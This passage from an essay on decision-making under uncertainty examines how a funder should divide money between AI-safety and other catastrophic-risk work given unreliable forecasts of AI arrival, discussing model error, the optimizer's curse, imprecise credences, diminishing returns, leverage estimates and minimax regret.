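Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor (2024), in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, make a stronger case against using such numbers. They argue that a forecaster can justify a probability to a sceptic by pointing to similar past events, deducing it from a theory, or relying on personal judgement and a good track record, and that all three fail for human extinction caused by AI. Whether they also fail for the date of AI's arrival is a separate question.

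The lack of similar past events is a problem for forecasts of both AI timelines and extinction. Narayanan and Kapoor reject the industrial revolution as a guide to how AI will transform society, and a forecast of when that transformation will come needs the same kind of guide. But they say similarity is a matter of degree. A forecast of next year's AI capabilities can draw on many earlier forecasts of the same sort, while a forecast of extinction has no precedent.

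Narayanan and Kapoor's complaint about theory applies fully to arrival dates. Scientists can estimate the chance of a catastrophic asteroid impact because they have observed thousands of small impacts and understand how frequency falls with size. Narayanan and Kapoor contrast this with attempts to predict the computing power that human-level AI will need by assuming that it must perform about as many computations as a human brain. Such predictions are a way to forecast when human-level AI will arrive, and they consider the assumptions far more tenuous than those about asteroids.

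Their argument about track records mostly doesn't apply to the dispute about early arrival. They imagine one forecaster who knows the true probability of every event, and another who also knows it but never reports a figure below 1%. They calculate that showing with 95% confidence that the perfect forecaster scores better would take around a hundred million forecasts under one common scoring method and a trillion under another, because the two forecasters differ only on very rare events. The dispute about early arrival is over probabilities like 20% and 70%, where mistakes show up much sooner. If events of some kind happen 20% of the time, a forecaster who always says 20% has about a 95% chance of being ahead of one who always says 50% after two dozen independent questions.

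Advanced AI can arrive only once, so the funder would have to judge forecasters by their record on nearer and smaller events. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that past skill at forecasting AI milestones is evidence of future skill, but they worry that a milestone precise enough to score may be too narrow to matter. They agreed with a Metaculus forecast that gave a 96% chance of "human-machine intelligence parity" before 2040, but only because the question defined parity by performance in graduate exams.

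Disagreement about extinction is also much larger than disagreement about timelines. In a 2022 forecasting tournament, the 75th-percentile estimate among AI experts was at least 100 times the 25th-percentile estimate among superforecasters. Ord's and Kokotajlo's probabilities of arrival within five years differed by a factor of about two and a half, though even that was enough to reverse the funder's decision.

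Narayanan and Kapoor don't object to private decision makers using these forecasts. They think a state needs to justify restrictions on people's freedom with reasons that the public can examine, and that guesses about extinction can't meet this standard. A philanthropist dividing her own money restricts nobody, so she doesn't need to meet it, but she still has to decide what to do with a poorly supported number. A reader commenting beneath the essay asked how Narayanan and Kapoor could be confident that restricting AI development would increase the risk if the probabilities are so unreliable. Similarly, if the philanthropist can't trust the 45% estimate, she can't treat late arrival as the safe assumption either.

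### Allowing for a wrong model

A probability from a model is only as good as the model. In work prompted partly by fears that the Large Hadron Collider might destroy the Earth, Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, wrote the problem as a formula:

P(X) = P(X|A) × P(A) + P(X|¬A) × P(¬A)

Here X is the event, A means the argument behind the estimate is sound, and ¬A means it isn't. A scientific report can supply only P(X|A), the probability of the event if the report's argument is sound. Suppose a report puts the probability of a catastrophe at one in a billion. A reader who thinks there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that the argument is flawed, and a 1 in 1,000 chance of catastrophe if it is, should put the probability at just over one in a million.

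For a timeline model, X is early arrival. The funder's model gives 40% and has an even chance of being sound, so if q is the probability of early arrival when it is unsound, the formula becomes

p = 0.4 × 0.5 + q × 0.5 = 0.2 + 0.5q

This explains the range of 20% to 70%. Since p reaches the break-even point of 40% when q is also 40%, the funder's decision depends on whether early arrival is more or less than 40% likely in the cases where her model doesn't help.

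Ord and colleagues say an argument is sound if its theory is adequate, the model built on that theory is adequate, and the calculations are correct. In a timeline model, the theory might be that growth in computing power and research effort drives AI progress, and the model might add that AI can automate coding once it reaches a particular time horizon. If the funder gives the theory a 70% chance of being adequate, the model a 75% chance given the theory, and the calculations a 95% chance of being correct, the chance that all three hold is 0.7 × 0.75 × 0.95, or about 50%. A 5% chance of calculation error isn't especially high, since they cite a check of papers in *Nature* and the *British Medical Journal* that found errors in roughly 11% of statistical results.

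They thought their correction mattered mainly for tiny probabilities and might otherwise only move an estimate from 10% to 10.001%. That is right if arguments are rarely flawed, but when the chance of a flaw is one half, the correction can move a 40% estimate down by 20 points or up by 30. They also point out that the direction of the error is predictable for a one-in-a-billion estimate, since almost any alternative is higher. It isn't predictable for a 40% estimate, so the funder knows only that the range is wider.

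The formula shows how much doubt is needed to change the decision. If the model gave 60%, p would be at least 0.6 × P(A), which stays above 40% as long as the model has more than a two-thirds chance of being sound. A funder who gives the model a better chance than that should choose AI-safety work, whatever probability she would assign if the model were unsound. A second argument would also help if its flaws were independent of the first's. Suppose two such models each give 40%, each has an even chance of being sound, and either one, if sound, would be enough to establish the figure. The chance that both are unsound is 25%, and the range for p narrows to between 30% and 55%. Timeline models that rely on the same METR measurements would narrow it less.

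The formula doesn't provide values for its own inputs. Narayanan and Kapoor point out that no model can estimate the probability that it is itself wrong, or what the risk would be in that case. Ord and colleagues agree that accurate values are usually unavailable, but think crude ones are good enough. Crude values can show that an estimate of one in a billion should be closer to one in a million, but they may not show whether q is 35% or 45%, which the funder needs to know.

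### Why the best-looking option disappoints

Someone who picks the option with the highest estimated value has probably overestimated it. Smith and Winkler (2006), in *The Optimizer's Curse*, showed that this happens even if the estimates are right on average.

Suppose two options are equally good, and the estimate of each has an independent, normally distributed error with mean zero and standard deviation σ. On average, the higher estimate overstates its option's value by σ/√π, or about 0.56σ. This excess grows with the number of options, as Luke Muehlhauser describes in *The Optimizer's Curse and How to Beat It*. With three equally good options it is about 0.85σ, and with ten about 1.54σ.

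In the funder's case the errors aren't independent, because she uses the same p to value both kinds of work. If her p is too high, she overvalues AI-safety work and undervalues other-risk work. Suppose the right probability is 40%, so that both are worth 4.8, and her estimate of p has a standard error of 10 points. If her estimate is too high by e, she chooses AI-safety work and overrates it by 12e. If it is too low by e, she chooses other-risk work and overrates it by 8e. On average she overrates her choice by about 0.8. If the errors in the two values were independent but the same size as here, the average would be about 0.58.

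She makes no mistake in this case, since the options are equally good, but she is disappointed later. Smith and Winkler (2007) corrected some of their simulation results but confirmed that the expected disappointment shrinks as the true values of the options move apart. The curse is therefore most severe near the break-even point, where a wrong choice does the least harm. It does more harm when an unreliable estimate exceeds a reliable one.

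The standard remedy is to shrink each estimate towards a prior, meaning what the funder expected before she saw the estimate, and to shrink less reliable estimates more. Smith and Winkler call this "disciplined skepticism". Suppose the funder's estimates are 5.4 for AI-safety work and 4.4 for other-risk work, and that she previously expected either kind to be worth about 4, with a standard deviation of 1. If the AI-safety estimate has a standard error of 2, its weight is 1/(1 + 4), or 0.2, and the adjusted estimate is 4 + 0.2 × 1.4 = 4.28. If the other estimate has a standard error of 0.5, its weight is 0.8 and the adjusted estimate is 4 + 0.8 × 0.4 = 4.32, so other-risk work is now slightly better. According to *Crossvalidation and the Disappointed Optimizer* (2019), shrinkage can change which option ranks first and leads to better decisions.

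After taking her doubts seriously, the funder has moved the whole budget from one side to the other without splitting it. The optimizer's curse is a good reason to distrust an unadjusted expected value, but it supports adjusting the estimate, which a funder can do without dividing the budget into buckets.

The difficulty is choosing the prior. According to *The optimizer's curse* (2026), a post on a Columbia University statistics blog, Smith and Winkler used hierarchical Bayesian analysis, which can estimate the prior from comparable cases. A foundation with hundreds of completed grants could use this method to learn how far grants usually fall short of their estimates. But it has no comparable set of past arrivals of transformative AI, so its prior for p would be another judgement.

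### Why only the average matters to a precise believer

Someone who thinks a rational person should have precise credences can accept that forecasts are unreliable and models fail, and still act on expected value.

Suppose the funder thinks the right value of p is equally likely to be 20% or 70%. AI-safety work is then worth either 2.4 or 8.4, an average of 5.4, and other-risk work is worth either 6.4 or 2.4, an average of 4.4. She would get the same values if she were certain that p was 45%, because the expected value of each option is a straight line in p and so depends only on the average of p. A bell curve centred on 45%, or a flat distribution from 20% to 70%, would also give the same values. The expected value of any fixed division of the budget between the two options is also a straight line in p, so it too depends only on the average.

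The same reasoning deals with model error, since setting q at 50% gives the funder her best guess of 45%. On this view, a probability is unreliable to the extent that new evidence would change it. That matters if the funder can wait and learn more before spending, but not if she has to spend now.

This reply defeats the argument for buckets if the funder can supply the average. The remaining dispute is whether the funder has good grounds for setting q at 50%, or at any other value.

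### Probabilities that come from ignorance

One can get a value of q by reasoning about how ignorant one is. In *Communicating effectively under Knightian norms*, the AI researcher Richard Ngo distinguishes between people who report what their model of the world implies and people who first adjust for what that model may have missed. For example, someone might be unable to imagine any future in which humans and aliens cooperate, but still report a 10% or 30% chance of cooperation because the subject is so hard to predict.

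Ngo thinks the adjustment is reasonable because people often don't know the right questions to ask. Someone guessing 200 years ago which science would be moving fastest in 2023 would have considered the sciences of the day, and probably some imagined ones, but would have missed computer science. Part of their uncertainty would have come from knowing that there were things they couldn't foresee, and no model of the known sciences could have accounted for that part. Ngo would estimate its size from evidence about the model, such as how long the person using it has thought about the subject and how many successful predictions it has produced.

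He suggests that such a belief is best reported as three percentages, one for true, one for false, and one for Knightian uncertainty. Lohn (2026), in *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk*, recommends something similar. He imagines a die on which someone has seen three faces, one with a star and two blank. The chance of rolling a star is at least one in six and at most four in six, and a person who assumed that the hidden faces resemble the visible ones would guess one in three. Lohn calls the lower figure Belief and the upper figure Plausibility, and attributes the gap between them to ignorance.

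The funder's model assigns 20 points to early arrival, 30 to late arrival and 50 to ignorance. She can turn these into a single probability in several ways.

| Treatment of the 50 points of ignorance | Credence in early arrival | Better use of the money |
|---|---|---|
| Count them all as late arrival | 20% | Other-risk work |
| Ignore them and rescale the rest | 40% | Neither |
| Divide them equally | 45% | AI-safety work |
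| Count them all as early arrival | 70% | AI-safety work |

Ngo admits that people often use the treatment in the top row when they report a belief. They add the uncertain part to "false" if they think the other side has the burden of proof. Two forecasters with the same model and the same doubts could therefore report 20% and 70% if they disagree about who has that burden. This may explain some of the disagreement between real forecasters. To help find out, a funder could follow Lohn's advice and ask experts to rate the strength of the evidence for an outcome separately from the evidence against it.

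Ngo doubts that this kind of uncertainty matters much in practice, since it is hard to plan for possibilities that nobody can describe. He thinks the best strategy is usually the one that a person's actual models support best. If the funder's model gave 55%, this advice would lead her to choose AI-safety work, but it gives 40%, which leaves her with a tie. Ngo allows that someone with very strong Knightian uncertainty should prepare more for the unexpected. But a bucket for late arrival doesn't do that, because late arrival is one of the outcomes the funder already had in mind.

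A reader commenting on Ngo's essay noted that doubting a pessimistic model is reassuring only if the beliefs one falls back on are themselves reassuring. Similarly, doubting a model that predicts early AI arrival lowers the probability of early arrival only if q is lower than the model's figure.

### Whether the belief should be a range

Anthony DiGiovanni thinks that people often have no good reason to pick one value for a quantity such as q. In a series of essays published in 2025, he argues that someone who wants to do the most good for everyone, including people in the far future, is unaware of many consequences of their actions and understands others only coarsely. Any precise value they assigned to the unknown consequences would be arbitrary. He concludes that they should represent their beliefs with a set of probabilities, or a range of expected values, and that if the ranking of two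 actions changes within the range, neither is better than the other.

DiGiovanni doesn't treat the range as uncertainty about a correct number that more thought would reveal, so averaging over it doesn't help. To average 20% and 70%, the funder has to weight them, and choosing equal weights needs as much justification as choosing 45% did.

He also doesn't mean that the two actions are exactly equal. In the example, if other-risk work were worth 8.5 in the late case instead of 8, the break-even probability would rise from 40% to about 41.5%. If the two actions had been exactly equal, this improvement would make other-risk work the better choice. But with a probability range from 20% to 70%, the funder still couldn't say which was better.

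Critics reply that the funder has to choose something, and that a best guess is a better basis than nothing. DiGiovanni accepts that the funder has to choose, but doesn't think this gives her a reason to favour either option. Defenders of precise probabilities can also reply that intuitive judgements often contain information that people can't put into words. Mathematicians can often tell that a conjecture is true long before anyone proves it, and forecasters do better than chance on political events that they can't model. A funder's feeling that q is nearer 60% than 30% may therefore be some evidence, even if she can't explain it.

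DiGiovanni trusts intuitions when people understand the mechanisms involved or have succeeded with similar problems before, and he thinks neither condition holds for effects on the far future. The critics have a stronger case on whether AI will arrive within five years, because forecasters have some record of success with AI progress and people will eventually learn the answer. They have a weaker case on the funder's leverage figures, 12 and 8, which depend on how much a grant improves humanity's long-term prospects. DiGiovanni's argument may therefore undermine those figures more than it undermines p.

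Another reply is that the unknowns should cancel out. If the funder has no idea whether the things she has missed make early arrival more or less likely, she can treat them as balanced and use even odds. DiGiovanni answers that not knowing which direction is more likely isn't evidence that both are equally likely. The result also depends on how she divides the possibilities. Even odds between "early" and "late" give q a value of 50%, but if she treated each of the next 20 years as equally likely and defined early as the next five, q would be 25% and p would be 32.5%, so the money would go to other-risk work.

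The hardest objection to answer is that ranges are arbitrary too. The 20% and 70% in the example come from a 50% chance that the model is sound, a precise number with no better support than the others. If the chance were 60%, the range would be 24% to 64%, and if it were 40%, the range would be 16% to 76%. A defender of ranges can respond that the decision is the same in all three cases, because each range includes the break-even probability of 40%. The defender can also point out that changing a single best guess from 35% to 45% reverses the decision. This response works as long as the break-even probability isn't near the end of a range. If it were 22%, the funder's decision would depend on an endpoint that she couldn't justify.

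Acting on a range of probabilities also raises a problem. The philosopher Adam Elga argued in 2010 that no plausible decision rule fits imprecise credences. Lennertz starts from this argument in *Imprecise Credences and Acceptance* and follows Sarah Moss in thinking that people with imprecise credences should identify with one precise credence and act on it when a decision comes up, rather than adopt a new rule. A funder who did this would still describe her beliefs with a range, but would put all her money on one side.

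Weatherson (2015) gives a reason to prefer ranges that doesn't depend on arbitrariness. Gordon Belot had described problems that no rational method seems likely to get right, but that someone with precise credences must be certain in advance of getting right. Weatherson argues that this objection doesn't extend neatly to people with imprecise credences. Because the argument concerns a special class of problems, it counts against requiring precise credences in general but doesn't show that a funder's credence in early arrival should be imprecise.

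The dispute is still open. Aldred and Tremlett (2026), in *Results*, reported on an online competition that drew 76 essays about cluelessness, the view that people can't tell which actions are better overall. The philosopher Elliott Thornley won first prize with a challenge to DiGiovanni's argument, but the judges did not award a further prize of up to $50,000 for an outstanding entry. Their decision is only weak evidence that the argument survived, since DiGiovanni was one of the three judges.

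### What follows for the funder

An unreliable probability is a reason to distrust a single expected value only if the funder's credence is imprecise. A wide distribution over arrival dates isn't enough, because a funder who adopted Ord's could still read a single probability off it and act on that. A wide distribution over p isn't enough either, because she can average over it to get a single probability.

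An imprecise credence is defensible here, although the evidence doesn't require one. It is hard to see what would justify choosing 45% over 35%, and the funder's decision in the example depends on that choice. A funder who trusts her judgement enough to choose a single probability can still maximise expected value.

A funder who distrusts a single expected value can no longer rank the two options, but that doesn't give her a reason to split the money. Unless the options are exactly tied, one of them is still better than any split, though she can't tell which.

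## When expected value alone recommends a split

In the example, a funder with a precise credence put all her money on one side because returns were constant. In practice, returns diminish as a cause runs out of good grants. The first grants for pandemic preparedness might pay for the strongest teams in the field, and later ones for teams the funder had already turned down. A funder with precise credences who cares only about expected value can then do best by dividing her budget. A defender of buckets therefore has to show that insurance adds something to the split that diminishing returns already justify.

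### Ten worldviews and twice the good

Karnofsky made this point with a short calculation. He guessed that in causes such as farm animal welfare or AI risk, tens of millions of dollars a year could pay for the best opportunities, and that ten times as much money would do only about twice as much good. Suppose a funder can choose among ten worldviews, and a tenth of her budget could pay for the best opportunities in any one of them. A tenth of the budget does an amount of good X in each of nine worldviews and 5X in the best one. Spreading the budget evenly does 5X + 9X = 14X of good, while putting it all into the best worldview does 2 × 5X = 10X.

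Spreading the budget evenly does 40% more good, even though the funder knows exactly how good each worldview is. She can do better still with an uneven split. If ten times the money does twice the good at every scale, she should give the best worldview about 53% of the budget and each of the others a little over 5%, which yields about 15.7X.

Karnofsky said the argument holds only for worldviews with reasonably similar expected value. In his set-up, if the best worldview is nine times as good as the rest, concentrating on it and spreading evenly both yield 18X. If it were 100 times as good, the best division would give it about 99% of the money. Coefficient Giving's current statement on worldview diversification includes a similar qualification.

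He also thought that uncertainty strengthened the case for spreading. Suppose the funder's estimates contain mistakes, so that one worldview really yields 1,000X and another yields nothing, and she doesn't know which ones they are. An even spread is sure to fund the 1,000X worldview and yields at least 1,008X. The worldview that looks best has a 10% chance of being the one worth 1,000X, a 10% chance of being worthless and an 80% chance of being worth 5X. Concentrating on it yields an average of 2 × (100X + 0 + 4X) = 208X, so spreading now yields nearly five times as much.

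This result still depends on diminishing returns. Under constant returns, concentrating would yield 10 × 104X = 1,040X and spreading about 1,011X, so the funder should concentrate. Allowing for possible mistakes almost removes the best worldview's advantage. A tenth of the budget is then worth 104X there and about 101X in each of the others, and diminishing returns favour spreading most strongly when the options are nearly equal. The calculation uses ordinary probabilities throughout, so a funder facing only risk in Knight's sense would reach the same answer.

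Karnofsky was unsure how much sense it makes to calculate expected value across worldviews, because some worldviews may rest on moral values that no common scale can compare. Coefficient Giving now considers this the most compelling reason to diversify. Disagreements about AI timelines are mostly not about morality, so the case for splitting funding between timelines depends more on diminishing returns.

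### The example with square-root returns

Suppose both kinds of work in the funder's example have square-root returns, so that four times the money does twice the good. Spending the whole budget on AI safety is still worth 12 if AI comes early, but spending half of it is worth about 8.5 instead of 6. The expected value of a split becomes

EV = 12p√s + 8(1 − p)√(1 − s)

The funder should move money towards AI safety until the next pound would do equal good on either side. The good done by the next pound is proportional to 12p/√s in AI-safety work and to 8(1 − p)/√(1 − s) in other-risk work. Setting these equal and solving for s gives

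s = (12p)² / ((12p)² + (8(1 − p))²)

| Credence in early arrival | Best share for AI-safety work | Value of the best split | Value of the better single option |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 12% | 6.8 | 6.4 |
| 40% | 50% | 6.8 | 4.8 |
| 45% | 60% | 7.0 | 5.4 |
| 70% | 92% | 8.7 | 8.4 |

At her best guess of 45%, the funder should give 60% of the budget to AI safety, which is worth 29% more than giving it the whole budget. The best allocation also no longer reverses suddenly at the break-even probability. When her credence moves from 39% to 41%, the best share for AI safety rises only from 48% to 52%. Someone who found the earlier all-or-nothing answer hard to believe may have been assuming, correctly, that returns diminish.

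The formula still needs a value of p, and its answer is only as reliable as that value. Across the credible range of 20% to 70%, the best share ranges from about an eighth of the budget to more than nine-tenths. Diminishing returns therefore give the funder a reason to split her budget but don't determine the shares.

Small errors in p now do little harm. If the right credence is 45% and the funder divides the money equally, as she would at 40%, she loses only about half a percent of the value. Cook (2022), in *How important are accurate AI timelines for the optimal spending schedule*, modelled how fast a funder should spend on AI risk and similarly found that small changes in credence between short and medium timelines had little effect on the best schedule, especially for a funder who began with roughly equal credence in each. Large changes mattered more. A funder who moved from near certainty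 in medium timelines to near certainty in short ones, and changed her spending to match, gained 40%.

Cook was extending a model that accounts for AI timelines, capital growth and diminishing returns. In *The optimal timing of spending on AGI safety work*, Cook and Corlouer (2022) had used it to argue that funders collectively should spend at least 5% of their capital on AI risk each year, and in some cases up to 35%. Funders were then spending at most 3%. Timelines therefore affect how fast to spend as well as which causes to fund.

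### How fast returns fall

Square-root returns are a convenient assumption, and the best share changes if returns fall at a different rate. Economists often use isoelastic returns, in which a given percentage increase in spending always lowers the value of the next dollar by the same percentage. The forum post *Pareto-Distributed Opportunities Imply Isoelastic Utility* links such returns to a world where a few opportunities are far better than the rest. According to the post, Open Philanthropy modelled the returns to the charity evaluator GiveWell this way in 2021, with an exponent of 0.375. With that exponent, ten times the money does about 4.2 times as much good, compared with 3.2 times under square-root returns and twice as much in Karnofsky's rough guess for other causes.

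| Returns | Share for AI safety at 20% | At 45% | At 70% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open Philanthropy's model of GiveWell | 7% | 63% | 97% |
| Square root | 12% | 60% | 92% |
| Karnofsky's guess | 20% | 57% | 86% |

The faster returns fall, the closer the best division moves to equal shares. At the best guess of 45%, the three answers are within six points of one another, so the rate hardly matters. It matters more at the ends of the range, but even with Karnofsky's guess the best share at 70% is more than four times that at 20%. Charities that prevent disease in poor countries may also be an unreliable guide to returns in AI safety.

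A funder can account for diminishing returns without choosing a curve for them. In a planning exercise for 2022, Coefficient Giving, then called Open Philanthropy, ranked potential grants by cost-effectiveness and went down the list until the money ran out. The ranking determined each cause's share, so nobody had to set the shares beforehand.

Suppose that in the example each cause has enough first-rate grants to absorb half the budget, and that its remaining grants are half as good. At a credence of 45%, a unit of money is worth 5.4 in first-rate AI-safety grants and 4.4 in first-rate grants for other risks, but only 2.7 and 2.2 in the second-rate ones. The funder should therefore split the budget equally, which funds all the first-rate grants in both causes. The same split is best at any credence between 25% and 57%. At 20% or 70%, second-rate grants in the favoured cause are worth more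 than first-rate grants in the other, so the whole budget should go to the favoured cause.

Expected value comes closest to recommending a fixed share here, because the same division is best over more than half of the credible range. But the division depends on the list of grants. If the second batch of AI-safety grants turned out to be as good as the first, the funder at 45% should spend everything on AI safety. Open Philanthropy adjusted its plans in this way. When the value of its assets changed, it reasoned that its allocation to GiveWell should change more than proportionally and its allocations to causes with less elastic returns should change less. It also considered that GiveWell had found opportunities that were much more cost-effective than either organisation had expected.

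Diminishing returns matter less to small donors. Karnofsky's 2016 essay recommends worldview diversification for relatively large funders, but he didn't think it made sense for an individual giving $100, or even $100,000, a year. Gifts that small don't use up a cause's best opportunities, so the donor faces roughly constant returns and should give everything to the cause where the next dollar does the most good.

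### Whether early arrival has the higher leverage

Researchers disagree about leverage (the 12 and the 8 in the formula) as well as dates. A common argument is that leverage is higher if AI arrives early, because the work is more neglected and the risk of an AI takeover is greater. In Forethought's research note *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026, also circulated as *Are short AI timelines really higher leverage*), Mia Taylor and William MacAskill accept both points but add that with more time, people concerned about AI could accumulate money, train researchers and improve their understanding of the problem. They note that the effective altruism community, which supplies many of these people, has historically grown by 10–25% a year.

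They compare three scenarios, in which AI becomes able to do all AI research and development by the end of 2027, 2035 or 2045. In each, they distinguish two ways to improve the long-term future. Making an AI takeover less likely is worth the reduction in risk multiplied by the value of the future without a takeover. Improving that future, for example by preventing a coup that uses AI, is worth the improvement multiplied by the chance of avoiding a takeover. Someone who looks only for the largest reduction in takeover risk therefore considers only one of these four quantities.

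Taylor and MacAskill each estimated the value of a future without an AI takeover, on a scale where 0 is a future after a takeover and 1 is the best achievable future. They multiplied the probabilities of avoiding a world controlled by fewer than 20 people, avoiding other catastrophes such as war and engineered pandemics, giving power to enough people with good values, and then avoiding serious failures of reflection or cooperation.

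| AI research fully automated by the end of | Taylor's estimate | MacAskill's estimate |
|---|---|---|
| 2027 | 0.21 | 0.044 |
| 2035 | 0.27 | 0.068 |
| 2045 | 0.14 | 0.043 |

Both gave the highest value to 2035. They thought very early arrival would make it more likely that a small group would seize power, and that late arrival would give China and other authoritarian governments more influence over the outcome. Taylor's four probabilities for 2045 actually multiply to about 0.16, but this doesn't change the order of her estimates. Their estimates for 2027 differ by a factor of almost five, mainly because she put the chance of giving power to enough people with good values at 57% and he put it at 16%.

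On these figures, someone trying to prevent a takeover should focus on the 2027 scenario instead of the 2035 one only if they can reduce the risk by at least 29% more in it, on Taylor's estimate, or 54% more, on MacAskill's. If they could reduce the risk by 1 percentage point in the 2035 scenario, they would need to reduce it by about 1.3 points (Taylor) or 1.5 points (MacAskill) in the 2027 one. Taylor and MacAskill find it plausible that experienced researchers and policymakers who can start immediately can do this.

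They doubt that funders do. It would be hard to spend tens of billions of dollars usefully before the end of 2027, but with more time, funders could build organisations and perhaps hire large numbers of AI workers. They therefore advise funders who want to prevent a takeover to focus on scenarios closer to 2035. For work on improving the future if no takeover happens, they tentatively favour scenarios around 2045.

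Taylor and MacAskill admit that the estimates behind this advice are fragile. Taylor called several of her figures "illegible guesses". She and MacAskill wrote that a slightly different model, or the same exercise on another day, could easily have made the future look most valuable in the 2027 scenario. They saw the framework as their main contribution, since it includes the value of the future as well as the reduction in risk.

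Greenblatt, who works at the AI-safety organisation Redwood Research, argued in a reply to Ord's essay on the Effective Altruism Forum that most people should instead focus on short timelines. Besides neglect, he gave three reasons why such work has higher leverage: plans are easier to design for a world that has changed little, riskier worlds offer more to gain from most kinds of work, and people avoid some biases when they think about the near future. He also put the chance of fully automated AI research at perhaps 25% within two and a half years and 50% within five.

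Greenblatt's advice conflicts with the note less than it appears to. He was mainly concerned with how skilled people should spend their time, and Taylor and MacAskill also think many experienced people should work on short timelines. The two sides disagree more about how much effort should go into making the future better if there is no takeover. Greenblatt said he was most sympathetic to the counterargument that a large fraction of the work should have this aim and that such work has more leverage on long timelines. He accepted neither claim, but he was very uncertain.

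They also disagree about what higher risk implies. Greenblatt expects most work to achieve more when the danger is greater. Taylor and MacAskill agree that there may be more risk to remove in the 2027 scenario, but they think the future this work would save is less valuable. Neither side has measured how much a grant reduces the risk in any scenario, and the comparison depends on this.

### Hedging and slow projects

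Ord's position is between the two. In his essay for Forethought, he recommends hedging against early arrival by giving short timelines somewhat more weight than their probability alone would warrant, because the world would be least prepared for them. Expected value alone can justify this extra weight, without any appeal to insurance. If returns are logarithmic, meaning that each doubling of the money adds the same amount of good, and both timelines have equal leverage, the best share for each timeline equals the funder's credence in it. If leverage is instead 12 for early arrival and 8 for late arrival, a 45% credence in early arrival gives it a 55% share.

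The logarithmic case also gives a reason to size buckets in proportion to the funder's credences. But the shares would match the credences only while leverage was equal across buckets, and they would have to change whenever the credences did.

Ord wants governments, civil society and academics to do more to hedge against early arrival. He thinks people working to make the AI transition go well are hedging strongly and may even be betting on early arrival. He would like them to take on more projects that need five years or longer. Different advice for the two groups makes sense under diminishing returns, because the value of the next grant depends on what people have already funded.

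The five-year book project keeps 80% of its value on Ord's timeline, so it should still beat a quick project of the same cost if it would otherwise do more than 1.25 times as much good. That threshold rises to about 1.8 times at a 45% chance of arrival within the five years, and to about 3.3 times at 70%. A slow project that would otherwise do three times as much good is therefore the better choice at a 20% or 45% chance of arrival, and slightly worse at 70%.

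Ord thinks such large advantages are fairly common, since a person's best option is often several times better than their second best. He guesses that a best option that takes five to ten years to produce results would still be best about half the time after allowing for AI timelines. He includes a further discount because AI safety and governance are probably more neglected now than they will be later. This favors immediate work, and he thinks the effect can be larger than the discount for late completion.

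Ord's evidence for the value of slow projects comes from successes. He and MacAskill launched Giving What We Can in 2009, and 17 years later more than 10,000 people had joined. When Ord met Allan Dafoe, ten years before writing the essay, Dafoe was trying to found the field of AI governance, which now has hundreds of practitioners. These cases show that slow projects can do a great deal of good, but not how often they do, because Ord doesn't count the organisations and fields that failed to grow.

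### Leverage in the formula

A funder who wants to use any of these arguments has to turn them into numbers. The square-root formula can be written as

s/(1 − s) = (12/8 × p/(1 − p))²

The first fraction in the brackets is the ratio of the two leverages, and the second is the odds of early arrival. Because the formula multiplies them, doubling the leverage of AI-safety work has the same effect on the budget as doubling the odds that AI comes early. If the funder's credence in early arrival is 45% but AI-safety work has a leverage of only 6 in the early case, she should divide her money as if her credence were 29% and the leverage were still 12. If the leverage is 24, she should divide it as if her credence were 62%.

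Taylor and MacAskill's estimates show how much this can matter. Suppose the funder's original figures assumed that the future would be equally valuable whenever AI arrived. She now multiplies the 8 for other-risk work by the ratio of the future's value in the late scenario to its value if AI arrives in 2027, and keeps her credence at 45%. For simplicity, she ignores any difference in the chance of a takeover.

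| Whose estimates she uses | Share for AI safety if late means 2035 | If late means 2045 |
|---|---|---|
| Taylor's | 48% | 77% |
| MacAskill's | 39% | 61% |

Under the same model, a funder would therefore give AI safety between 39% and 77% of the budget, depending on which of the two colleagues' estimates she adopted and which late date she had in mind.

The example assigns zero value to AI-safety work if AI comes late, but Greenblatt replies that he expects work aimed at short timelines to transfer fairly well to longer ones. If that value were 4 instead, the best share for AI safety would rise from 60% to 75% at a credence of 45%, and from 12% to 43% at a credence of 20%. Giving pandemic preparedness some value if AI comes early would lower these shares.

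If the estimated ratio of leverages could be wrong by a factor of two in either direction, and the credence in early arrival could be anywhere from 20% to 70%, the best share for AI safety ranges from 3% to 98%. Even if the funder knew that the probability of early arrival was exactly 45%, uncertainty about leverage would still leave a range of 27% to 86%.

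## How a split insures against a wrong forecast

Diminishing returns can justify a split even for a funder who knows every probability exactly. The original example assumes constant returns, so any reason to split there must come from not knowing the probability. In that example, AI-safety work is worth 12 in the early case, other-risk work is worth 8 in the late case, and the probability of early arrival lies between 20% and 70%.

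Economists have studied rules for people who can't settle on one probability. Two of the best known lead a funder to split her money, though in different shares.

### Minimax regret

An allocation's regret is how much less good it does than the best allocation for the correct probability. Suppose the funder gives a share s to AI safety. If the correct probability is 20%, she should have given everything to other risks. Each unit she gave to AI safety does 4 less good than it would have done there, so her regret is 4s. If the correct probability is 70%, each unit she gave to other risks does 6 less good than it would have done in AI safety, so her regret is 6(1 − s). Regret is zero at 40% and grows towards both ends of the range, so she only needs to check the ends to find her largest regret.

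Under the minimax-regret rule, she picks the share that makes her largest possible regret as small as it can be. Giving more to AI safety raises her regret at 20% and lowers it at 70%, so the best she can do is make the two equal:

4s = 6(1 − s), so s = 60%

Her regret is then at most 2.4. If she gave everything to AI safety it could reach 4, and if she gave everything to other risks it could reach 6. The share also equals the distance from the break-even probability to the top of her range, divided by the width of the range:

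s = (0.7 − 0.4)/(0.7 − 0.2) = 60%

She leans towards AI safety because her range extends further above 40% than below it, so neglecting AI safety is the larger of the two mistakes she could make.

The economist Charles Manski derived this share for a general class of problems. Manski (2025), in *Econometrics for Credible Policy Choice under Uncertainty*, describes a planner who must assign treatment A or treatment B to each member of a large group of similar people, when the evidence doesn't settle which treatment is better. Let M(A) be the most by which A could beat B on average, and M(B) the most by which B could beat A. The planner who minimises the largest regret gives treatment B to this fraction of the group:

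M(B)/(M(A) + M(B))

If B is AI-safety work, M(B) is 6 and M(A) is 4, which gives 60% again.

Manski's formula requires the total value to be a sum over the people treated, and the possible values to lie within known bounds. If each treatment is better in at least one of the situations that the planner thinks possible, the fraction assigned to each is strictly between 0 and 1. A split is still best if the planner cares about some other continuous, increasing function of the average outcome. For example, if the funder judges losses by proportion (a logarithmic function), her share for AI safety is 53%, and she is guaranteed at least two-thirds of the best attainable value.

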